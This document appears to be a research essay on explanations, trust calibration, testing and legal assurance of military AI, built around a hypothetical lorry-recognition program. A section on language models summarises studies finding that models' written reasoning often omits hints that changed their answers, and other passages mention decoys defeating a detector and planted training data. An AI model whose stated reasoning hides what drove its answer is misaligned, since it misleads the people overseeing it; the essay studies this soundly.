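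On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, so they may have learned to discount its answers. This may also explain why DARPA's programme found explanations more helpful when the AI was wrong. A bad reason reveals the AI's mistake to an operator who already has some idea of the right answer, but it may convince one who doesn't.

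*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Neither explanations from the AI nor a display of its confidence made a significant difference.

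The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. If people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. If the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI. If so, a force might gain more by training analysts to recognise vehicles than by adding explanations to the program, at least while the analysts are still better than the program at recognising them.

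Some explanations may still help. The analysis compares the average results of experiments with and without explanations, and the experiments varied enormously, so good and bad explanations can cancel out. The average also doesn't show which explanations are worth building. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance, which it attributed mainly to researchers' use of different methods.

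### Making it cheaper to check

In the successful cases, the explanation made the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a set of five studies with 731 participants. People had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help, and in some conditions an explanation highlighted the AI's proposed path. Explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, where people could check the answer themselves, but they did in hard mazes, because checking whether a highlighted path runs into a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

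People in these studies seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they stood to gain. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer, and that most do not. A reader who sees a highlighted phrase in a beer review still has to make the same judgement as before. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, participants could compare the agent's reasoning with information it had not taken into account.

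For the analyst, the most useful explanation may be a pointer to evidence. Suppose she needs ten seconds to search the footage for a gun mount, but only two if the program takes her to the clearest frame. In ten minutes she could then check 300 labels instead of 60. A saliency map on the original blurred frame would save her much less time. But the clearest frame only shows evidence for the program's answer, so the display should probably also include the frame that fits the label worst.

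Showing people the case for a second answer does not guarantee a better decision. Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low and only the top answer otherwise. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helps little when people can't work out the right answer themselves.

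Explanations can also expose a fault in the whole model. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Of 27 students with some knowledge of machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its answers, and only 3 did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The explanations rightly lowered trust, and the fault was easy to recognise because everyone knew that snow is not part of a wolf. But the students had time to think and were judging a model, which is a tester's job. If the lorry program relies on barracks walls, it is better for a tester to discover this before deployment than for every analyst to notice it on every label.

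Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran a study with 199 participants to test interfaces that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Choosing an interface by asking operators what they like may therefore favour one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

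### Uncertainty, corrections and practice

A confidence score is the simplest alternative to an explanation, and Bansal's review tasks show why it is hard to improve on. The AI made 8 mistakes on the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. A participant could therefore find nearly all the mistakes by concentrating on half the reviews, and the score took almost no effort to read. It was this useful partly because the researchers had corrected the AI's badly calibrated scores before the experiment. It couldn't help with the eighth mistake, which the AI made with high confidence.

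A confidence score shows the analyst which cases to check, and an explanation may help her check them. The research that DAIS describes recommends both, so that users can see where a system is reliable and where it isn't. It would be sensible to build the calibrated score first, then add explanations for the low-confidence cases if tests show that explanations improve decisions. On an unfamiliar road the score may be wrong, so the analyst will need another warning sign, such as seeing that the nearest training images look nothing like the vehicle in front of her.

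Correcting a chatbot's answer may do more to calibrate trust than explaining it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates how much a user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, then intervenes when the two differ. Their design used explanations to counter over-trust, but the gap also narrowed in all six cases where over-trust was followed by a correction. Six cases from 15 sessions, without a controlled comparison, are weak evidence. An observer's ratings also determine the chatbot's trustworthiness score, so the gap can narrow because that score rises after a correction, even if the user's trust stays the same. That may still be the right outcome, since fixing an error makes the output more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the user has become better at judging the next output.

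Practice with feedback works better for that. The process-plant operators who saw a diagnosis program fail during training later checked it more thoroughly, and the StarCraft players benefited from seeing the AI's good and bad behaviour side by side. It is hard to tell how much of the players' improvement came from the explanations and how much from guided study of the AI's failures. A fair comparison would give another group the same time with the same recordings but no explanations. If that group did as well, an armed force could spend its money on failure cases instead of explanations.

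Contrasting examples could also help operators when software changes overnight. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people gave feedback to an agent and then judged whether the resulting update had improved it. They judged updates more accurately, and their trust was better calibrated, when they saw situations in which the old and new versions behaved differently. A pilot with ten minutes before a flight would probably learn more from five such situations than from a general description of how the new software makes decisions.

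### A language model's stated reasons

Many armed forces now use large language models to summarise reports and draft plans. These models can give their reasons in ordinary prose, which an analyst can read more easily than a table of weights. But a model generates its reasons as text, in the same way as its answers, so they may not be faithful to what determined the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left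 out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail are poor signs that reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer.

An intelligence unit could easily reproduce this by accident. Suppose a report in the model's input says that another officer thinks the lorry is military. The model agrees and gives reasons about the lorry's shape and route, without mentioning the officer. The analyst now thinks she has two independent opinions, but the model may only be repeating the officer's.

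Models can also give unfaithful reasons without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. A model can be consistent on ordinary questions and still leave out something that influenced its answer, so the low figure is compatible with Chen's 25%.

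Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiments with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through several steps to use the hint, its reasoning almost always showed those steps. A long calculation is difficult to do without writing it down, whereas a brief remark can change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

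By this logic, an analyst should give more weight to a model's reasons for a supply plan, where she can follow the distances and fuel loads step by step, than to its reasons for a quick judgement that a lorry is military. She can test the quick judgement better by deleting the other officer's opinion from the input and asking again than by reading the model's reasons.

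## How a system is shown to deserve trust before use

An analyst can rerun one question with another officer's opinion deleted, but she cannot test a whole program while labels are waiting, so other people have to test it before it reaches her. The British rules for this testing are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. The ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a neural network reached a particular decision. It therefore relies heavily on testing, which can show how often a system fails even if nobody can explain its individual outputs. On this view, the analyst's trust should rest mainly on the program's test record.

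### From a stated use to a retest

Suppose the British Army wants the lorry program. The project team starts by writing down what the program is for and the conditions in which it has to work (its operational design domain), such as daylight, clear air and the roads of one valley. The team then sets performance targets, identifies everyone the program could affect, including drivers on the road, and assesses the risks. Senior officials review that assessment. If the risks are major, they should also agree a written reason for using AI rather than an older technology. Engineers can usually trace a requirement to the code that meets it in ordinary software, but they often can't with machine learning.

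The team then collects pictures and must keep them in three separate sets. Engineers train the program on the first set and use the second to decide when it has learned enough. A separate verification team checks the result with the third. If the developers could see the third set, they might tune the program to it, and its score would no longer show how well it handles unfamiliar lorries. Where possible, the verification team should collect its own pictures, including some at and beyond the edge of the stated conditions. The team must also record where all the data came from, so that investigators can later look for pictures that an enemy planted or a contractor mislabelled.

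In laboratory tests, the verification team must show that the program works across the stated conditions and behaves safely outside them, for example by withholding its labels when dust hides the road. The tests produce error rates for each condition, which help the official responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. The program must come with a record of its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, so that another unit can check them before reusing the program. Operators must at least learn which conditions it was built for.

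Trials with users come next, and they test the analyst and the program together. Testers can plant wrong labels and count how many the analyst accepts. The ministry requires teams to involve users in testing, including after a system is retrained, and expects user training to help people calibrate their trust. But it lets each team choose its own criteria for success, so a careless team could ask analysts whether they like the display without testing whether they notice the program's mistakes.

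The risk rating determines who approves the program. The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, decides on severe and critical risks, although in exceptional cases a minister does. Central committees handle major risks, and individual services can handle lesser ones. Programs that contribute to the use of force also go to the ministry's AI policy unit, and lawyers review weapons separately.

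One weakness of the rating is that it measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If the main safeguard is the analyst's check, a team that assumes she catches most errors can give the program a lower rating and send it to a less senior official. Because people readily over-rely on automation, the team should have to show how many errors she catches before counting her check as a safeguard.

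Once the program is in use, the unit must monitor its performance and check that conditions still match the stated ones. In war, checking conditions is easier than monitoring performance, because a unit can measure dust long before it learns what a lorry was carrying. Each major defence organisation also sends the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors can examine.

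If engineers retrain the program on dusty pictures, they must test its old skills as well as the new one, because learning to handle dust can make a network worse at clear-air pictures. They also need new evidence that the program works after any substantial change to the computer that runs it.

### An assurance case for the lorry program

By now the team has requirements, error rates, trial results and a monitoring plan, and an official has to decide whether they justify using the program. An assurance case organises this material into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. That definition comes from *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked in the Pentagon's central AI office. In the paper's framework, the main claim to support for any AI system is that, within its defined scope,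 it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks.

For the lorry program, the main claim might be that it helps analysts find military vehicles on the valley's roads, in daylight and clear air, without adding an unacceptable risk to civilians. Four smaller claims could support it:

1. The program marks fewer than 1% of civilian lorries as military with a confidence above 0.9. The evidence is that it marked none of 300 different civilian lorries that the verification team filmed in the valley. The argument is that these lorries are typical of the traffic there.
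2. Analysts catch most of the wrong marks. In a trial, they rejected 45 of 60 planted errors. The argument is that they had their usual workload and didn't know which marks were false.
3. The program withholds its labels in conditions it can't handle. It did so for all 100 test clips of dust and darkness. The argument is that these clips cover the range of dust and darkness that the valley produces.
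4. These results will stay true after updates. The evidence is a release plan that blocks each new version until it passes the same tests. The argument is that the tests would reveal any important loss of skill.

Setting the case out like this shows a critic where to attack it. If the team filmed all 300 lorries on one market day, the first argument fails even though the evidence is accurate. The first claim also undermines the second. The trial contained many errors, which kept the analysts alert, but if the program is as good as claimed, the analysts will see few errors in the field and may stop looking. The team should repeat the trial with errors as rare as it expects in the field.

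Reviewing the evidence together can also expose faults that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts while security testers examine its software for familiar weaknesses. Neither group checks whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a misleading pattern.

However, a neat assurance case can still be wrong, and reviewers may disagree about whether to accept it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report on workshops about certifying AI, identifies a lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem. Reviewers need to know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may want to hide parts of the case to protect trade secrets. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence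 in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. People can become confident and accept a case on weak evidence, especially if their careers depend on fielding the system, so at least one reviewer should have nothing to gain from approval.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Testers cannot conclude from 300 successes that the program never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, testers set that chance equal to 5%:

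(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none fail, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

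Even if the program wrongly marks only 1% of civilian vehicles with high confidence, it could make 98 such mistakes among the 9,800 that pass on the first road in the earlier example. That many mistakes may be tolerable if a mark only prompts the analyst to look again, but a mark would be a poor basis for an attack.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 video frames of each of ten lorries, and the program tends to get all the frames of a lorry right or all of them wrong. The team would then have only ten useful trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Similarly, if the trials used 300 different lorries but only ten drove through dust, the failure rate in dust could be as high as 26%, even though the overall result would look strong.

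Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes expensive. Four kinds of weather, three times of day and three kinds of background make 36 combinations, and 300 clean trials of each would require 10,800 lorries. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the realism, availability and adequacy of data among the main problems for Pentagon testers. Simulated lorries are cheaper, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends that test plans specify how testers will check the simulation. The British ministry adds that AI may respond to features of artificial data that people wouldn't notice.

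The battlefield may also contain a different mix of conditions from the test. Suppose the program fails on 0.5% of lorries in clear air and 15% in dust. If 5% of the test pictures are dusty, its overall failure rate in the test is about 1.2%. If 60% of the lorries at the front drive through dust, the rate there is 9.2%. Testers can correct for this if they can predict the mix and know the failure rate in each condition, but they won't know the rate for a condition that nobody thought to test.

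An enemy will look for such conditions. Ben Fawcett's *Trust in AI for Operations*, published by Wavell Room, describes a US Marine Corps exercise with a system that detected people approaching a base. A group of soldiers dressed as trees got past it, and hiding under a cardboard box also worked. Fawcett, who works for a company that develops tools for making AI robust, thinks the detector was almost certainly a basic prototype. Even so, 300 successful tests on soldiers walking normally would not show whether a system could detect a soldier in a box. An enemy who finds a trick that works will use it again, so a failure rate of 1% in testing could rise to nearly 100% in an attack.

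Testers also need people who deliberately try to defeat a system. Their results can't be turned into a general failure rate, because nobody can take a random sample of an enemy's future tricks. An assurance case should report which tricks these people tried and how long they took to find one that worked.

### Binding rules and guidance

JSP 936 covers most defence AI, from targeting to personnel software, and staff have to follow it wherever it uses the word "must". It is ministry policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and a team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry describes the policy in the cover note as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

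The difference between "must" and "should" also affects how much explanation operators get. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* connects the policy to Roff and Danks's recommendations, which include designs that operators can understand. The ministry requires relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system. Teams *must* also test the system across its stated conditions, but designing its models to explain their outputs is only a "should". Prioritising testing seems reasonable given the mixed evidence on explanations, provided teams do the testing.

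Outsiders can't easily tell whether a British military AI system deserves trust. The Ministry of Defence published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork*, in 2025. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* says it shows that every major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The appointments establish who should ask for evidence, but not whether any system has passed its tests. *JSP 936*, a resource page for the British training cards, says that the policy's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of the policy. Pulse Augur, a site that summarises research, says the review highlights practical difficulties in carrying the policy out.

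The main binding American rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023, covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Weapons must be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Testers must try them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test them again after changes. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The lorry program probably falls outside the directive if it runs in a separate office and only sorts footage, but it may fall within it if engineers build the same classifier into an armed drone.

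The Pentagon relies largely on guidance for the details of testing. It advises testers to break a mission and a system into parts and test them repeatedly to build up evidence. Pomales and Charnetzki (*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, 2025) similarly urge the department to treat testing as a process that starts with a system's design rather than as a single event. The department admits that its measures of how people work with autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. Kapusta and colleagues' framework is a proposal, but it could speed up approval because developers would know early what evidence they will need.

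CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for measuring trust, published its guidebook on autonomous weapons on 11 April 2025. According to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes, Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues recommend ways to develop and test weapons that use machine learning. They consider both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. A weapons programme could ignore their recommendations and still comply with Directive 3000.09.

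The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is also advisory, and describes itself as "food for thought" for EU defence ministries and industry. It recommends a shared register of AI risks, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI, and more runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. For the lorry program, a runtime check might turn off the labels when the picture no longer resembles the test data. Such checks help with conditions that testers missed, but engineers have to test them too. Several of its authors work for arms companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, which know the engineering well but also have an interest in rules they can meet.

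### Why language models are harder to test

The lorry program has one job, and each of its labels is either right or wrong. An armed force may use a single large language model to summarise reports, draft orders, plan supplies and suggest targets. Each use needs its own claim and evidence, because a model that summarises well may be poor at arithmetic. Its answers are also harder to mark. A summary can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the one report that matters, and two experts may disagree about whether that omission was a failure. Testers also have to repeat their checks when the company releases a new version.

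Basic testing of a model's answers is a large but feasible job. If an expert takes ten minutes to judge each answer, and the military wants 300 answers judged for each of 20 uses, testing one model takes 1,000 hours. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies that could supply frontier models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company updated its model four times a year, testing every update would take 32,000 hours a year, or about 18 full-time experts. The Pentagon could afford that many, but they would have no time left for trials with users, attempts to defeat the models, or tests of what happens when one model's output becomes another's input.

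Testers can find a bad model much faster than they can establish that a model is good. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark on which models invented answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models have probably been replaced since, and the rate depends on the questions. But if a model failed 27% of the time at some military task, testers would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in ten answers.

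*Trust but Verify: The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models* (Perry, 2026), published by the US Air Force's Air University, gives commanders a way to compare language models. Michael Perry, an Air Force officer, divides trustworthiness into character (ethics, fairness and safety), competence (truthfulness, robustness and privacy) and control (transparency and accountability). He weights 22 measures between 0.8 and 1.5. He gives truthfulness some of the highest weights, and gives privacy the lowest because he expects secure networks to protect secrets.

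The scheme makes commanders think about which failures matter most. Perry observes, for instance, that a civilian safety filter may block questions about explosives that a bomb-disposal team needs to ask. He also argues that during fast operations commanders should rely on prior vetting rather than ask a model for explanations, and leave detailed ones for later reviews. This agrees with the British emphasis on testing, but such reliance makes good vetting essential.

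Perry's scores can't provide that vetting. He took his data from a 2024 benchmark and had none on control. He compared 13 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were already old when the paper came out in March 2026. The measures used such different scales that he couldn't apply his weights numerically, so he compared the models' rankings and used his judgement. A ranking doesn't show how much better the best model was than the next, or whether any of them was good enough.

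Perry calls accuracy under misleading questions "nonnegotiable" and gives it a weight of 1.5, but the weights add up to 26.9, so a model that failed that measure completely and got full marks on everything else would still score 94%. A commander would do better to set a minimum for each essential measure and reject any model that falls below it, much as Balis and O'Neill let a zero at one trust point override the rest.

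Perry also thinks a chatbot inherently satisfies the requirement for human judgement in Directive 3000.09, since a person asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the final decision. A person's presence doesn't show that she exercised judgement, and testers can only find out whether she does by giving her some bad answers.

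### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that required it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by statute. The board therefore can't waive tests that Congress requires by law, such as operational tests of major weapons before full production. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules.

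There are good reasons to move faster. War on the Rocks, which is critical of how the Pentagon has carried out the strategy, says that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. Certifying that software is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while companies update their models every few months or even weeks. A model that took 18 months to approve could be several versions out of date when it is first used, and less accurate than a newer one. Delay also leaves people using existing methods, which have their own errors. Kapusta and colleagues attribute slow adoption partly to uncertainty about what testers require, so clearer requirements could save time without weakening the tests.

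The Pentagon has reduced its capacity to test while asking for faster results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half. War on the Rocks reports that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models. The department's responsible-AI office began to develop clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The department now depends heavily on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models, which have an interest in choosing tests their models pass.

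A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 repeated the 30-day target. It named assurance as one of its four pillars and called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but it assigned no office to carry out assurance and provided no money for it. The strategy had set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pentagon's priority AI projects. War on the Rocks reports that the department missed that deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status.

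Thirty days could be enough to test a model that drafts routine summaries, if the testers already had questions, marking rules and staff. Thirty days is probably too short for a model that helps choose targets, because trials with users and attempts to deceive the model take longer. A sensible policy would set different deadlines for different uses. Fawcett recommends starting with low-risk tasks, and CNAS recommends ways to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. A unit could also run a new model alongside the old one for a few weeks and compare their answers without acting on those from the new model.

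War on the Rocks expects rushed testing to make operators avoid AI, because they won't trust a model whose failures nobody has identified. It also warns that fluent answers with precise coordinates may make operators defer to the model too much. The same officer could do both, accepting a model's plans for a month and then abandoning it after one serious mistake. Test results could prevent both reactions by showing her beforehand where the model tends to fail.

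Such results are scarce, at least in public, for some systems already in use. The latest public figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting program, date from 2024. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Engineers may have closed that gap since, but according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure that could show whether they have.

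## What a commander must be able to justify

Test results show how often a system fails, but a commander has to justify a particular attack. Suppose the analyst reports that a lorry in the valley is military, and the commander must decide whether to strike it. The law of armed conflict gives him the same duties whether the report began with a program, a scout or an informant. None of those duties expressly requires an explanation. Whether he needs one depends on what he must know to carry out his duties, and on how much of that the state has already established.

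### Duties before and after an attack

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists attackers' main duties: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them. The detailed rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law.

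Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. The commander must know what the program's labels mean, because a "military vehicle" is not always a lawful target, and a civilian vehicle sometimes is. He normally may not attack an army ambulance, but he may attack a farm lorry full of rockets. He also needs to know how often the program errs in conditions like those of the planned attack. He can learn the meaning of the labels and the error rates from the state's review, but the review can't establish whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target. If he doubts whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires him to presume that the person is.

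Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If software estimates the harm, the commander must know what it counts and how old its data are. The state can vouch for the method, such as its tables of what each bomb does to a building, but not for who is in the street at the time of the attack. In the Galić case in 2003, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. By that standard, an attack is harder to justify if the commander ignored a warning on his screen than if he never received it.

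The duty to take precautions requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if he learns that it would be unlawful. He therefore needs to know what further checks he could make, how long they would take, and whether two reports that agree are independent. The state's tests can show that an abort command works and how quickly. With an autonomous weapon, he makes most of these judgements before launch, so he must also know what it will search for, where and for how long.

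Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute article, explains that legal reviewers usually consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. The commander may assume that the weapon is lawful within the limits the review sets, but he has to know those limits and get new legal advice before going beyond them. Boothby expects reviews to cover decision-support systems as well. But states might not treat a program that only sorts footage as a weapon, so the commander shouldn't assume that lawyers have reviewed the lorry program just because engineers have tested it.

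Under the doctrine of command responsibility in the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or refer them for investigation. This doctrine may not cover an attack based on an AI program's error, because a program can't commit a crime and an analyst who accepts a false label in good faith probably hasn't committed one either. The state is still responsible for its forces, and the commander for his own decision to attack, so he must know about faults found since the state's review. If three units have reported that the program labels farm lorries as military, he can't rely on an approval that predates those reports.

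### What official bodies demand

The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Explainability is not on the list. The closest requirement, under traceability, is that relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it (quoted in Wood 2026). Directive 3000.09 repeats this requirement, but the philosopher Nathan Wood observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the directive doesn't explore how to establish that understanding.

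In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for AI, including "explainability and traceability". This principle calls for AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review and validation. NATO kept the principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The word "appropriately" lets each member decide how much its commanders need to understand.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. These effects are what the weapon does in the field, which a commander could explain from good tests without being able to trace each output through a neural network. The ICRC's position is largely unchanged. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November it urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous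 weapons and those that directly target people.

All three bodies require people to understand the system and its effects, and training and test results can provide that understanding. A force could therefore satisfy all three without showing a commander why a program labelled a particular lorry the way it did.

### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

States spent much of 2026 arguing over similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their expert group was drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if attackers can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The draft also calls on states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", train commanders and operators in a system's limitations,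 and reduce automation bias, but it doesn't use the word "explainability".

A reference to explainability was later added to the text, then removed. On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised paragraph on understanding these weapons. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations objected to terms in it that had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. Explainability was probably one of them. He had also changed the paragraph to require only that a system *can* be understood, because states can't easily ensure that anyone understands it.

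The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. But at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, in den Bosch said the report still requires that people can understand how these weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

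In November the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States and Russia consider existing law enough. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the wording on human control and judgement creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

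For now, commanders have the same duties as before the talks. Even a binding treaty based on the draft might not affect the lorry program, since the draft covers only autonomous weapons. The program falls outside the draft if an analyst and a commander decide on each strike, however little they check.

### Three uses for an explanation

The legal case for explainability is stronger for some decisions than for others. A commander might want an explanation when choosing whether to use a system, when judging a single recommendation, or when accounting for a result.

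Before deployment, an explanation can reveal that a system gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system reached its answers, because the same reasoning might later produce a disastrous error. The lorry program, for instance, might pass its tests by recognising barracks walls and then mislabel any farm lorry parked beside one.

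When considering a single strike, the commander can use an explanation to decide what to check, for example where to send a drone for another photograph. If the explanation is faithful, this helps him carry out his duty to verify the target.

After a mistaken strike, investigators need to find the cause to prevent another. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but argues that others can usually identify and understand a human error and learn from it. With AI, this may take too long or be impossible. A force that can't find the fault must either withdraw the system everywhere or risk repeating the mistake.

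### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, beginning with weapons that contain little or no AI. A soldier who fires an anti-radiation missile needs to know when it will work and when it won't. Knowing why might help him learn this faster, but he doesn't need an engineer's understanding of the missile. The opacity of some AI is also fairly harmless. Software that flies a dogfight may choose manoeuvres nobody can explain, but Wood thinks it is much less likely to attack the wrong target.

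He then considers opaque weapons that work without supervision, so nobody is there to read their explanations during a mission. A commander could ask beforehand how such a weapon would respond to what it might encounter, but the answer would depend on angles, temperatures and lighting that nobody can predict. A full list of conditions and responses would be too long to use, and a short one might leave out the case that matters.

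If a person does supervise the weapon, Wood expects the explanation to be either too short to include the subtle factors behind many errors or too long to use in combat. Even a clear explanation can mislead. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps of a photograph of a dog look almost the same, although one shows the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute.

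Wood's last worry is that armed forces may treat explainability as a "check box" and conclude that anyone can operate a system that provides explanations, or that training on one system is enough for the next. They would then cut the training that teaches people when to doubt the machine. He accepts that explanations are valuable, but mainly to designers and to engineers who investigate faults.

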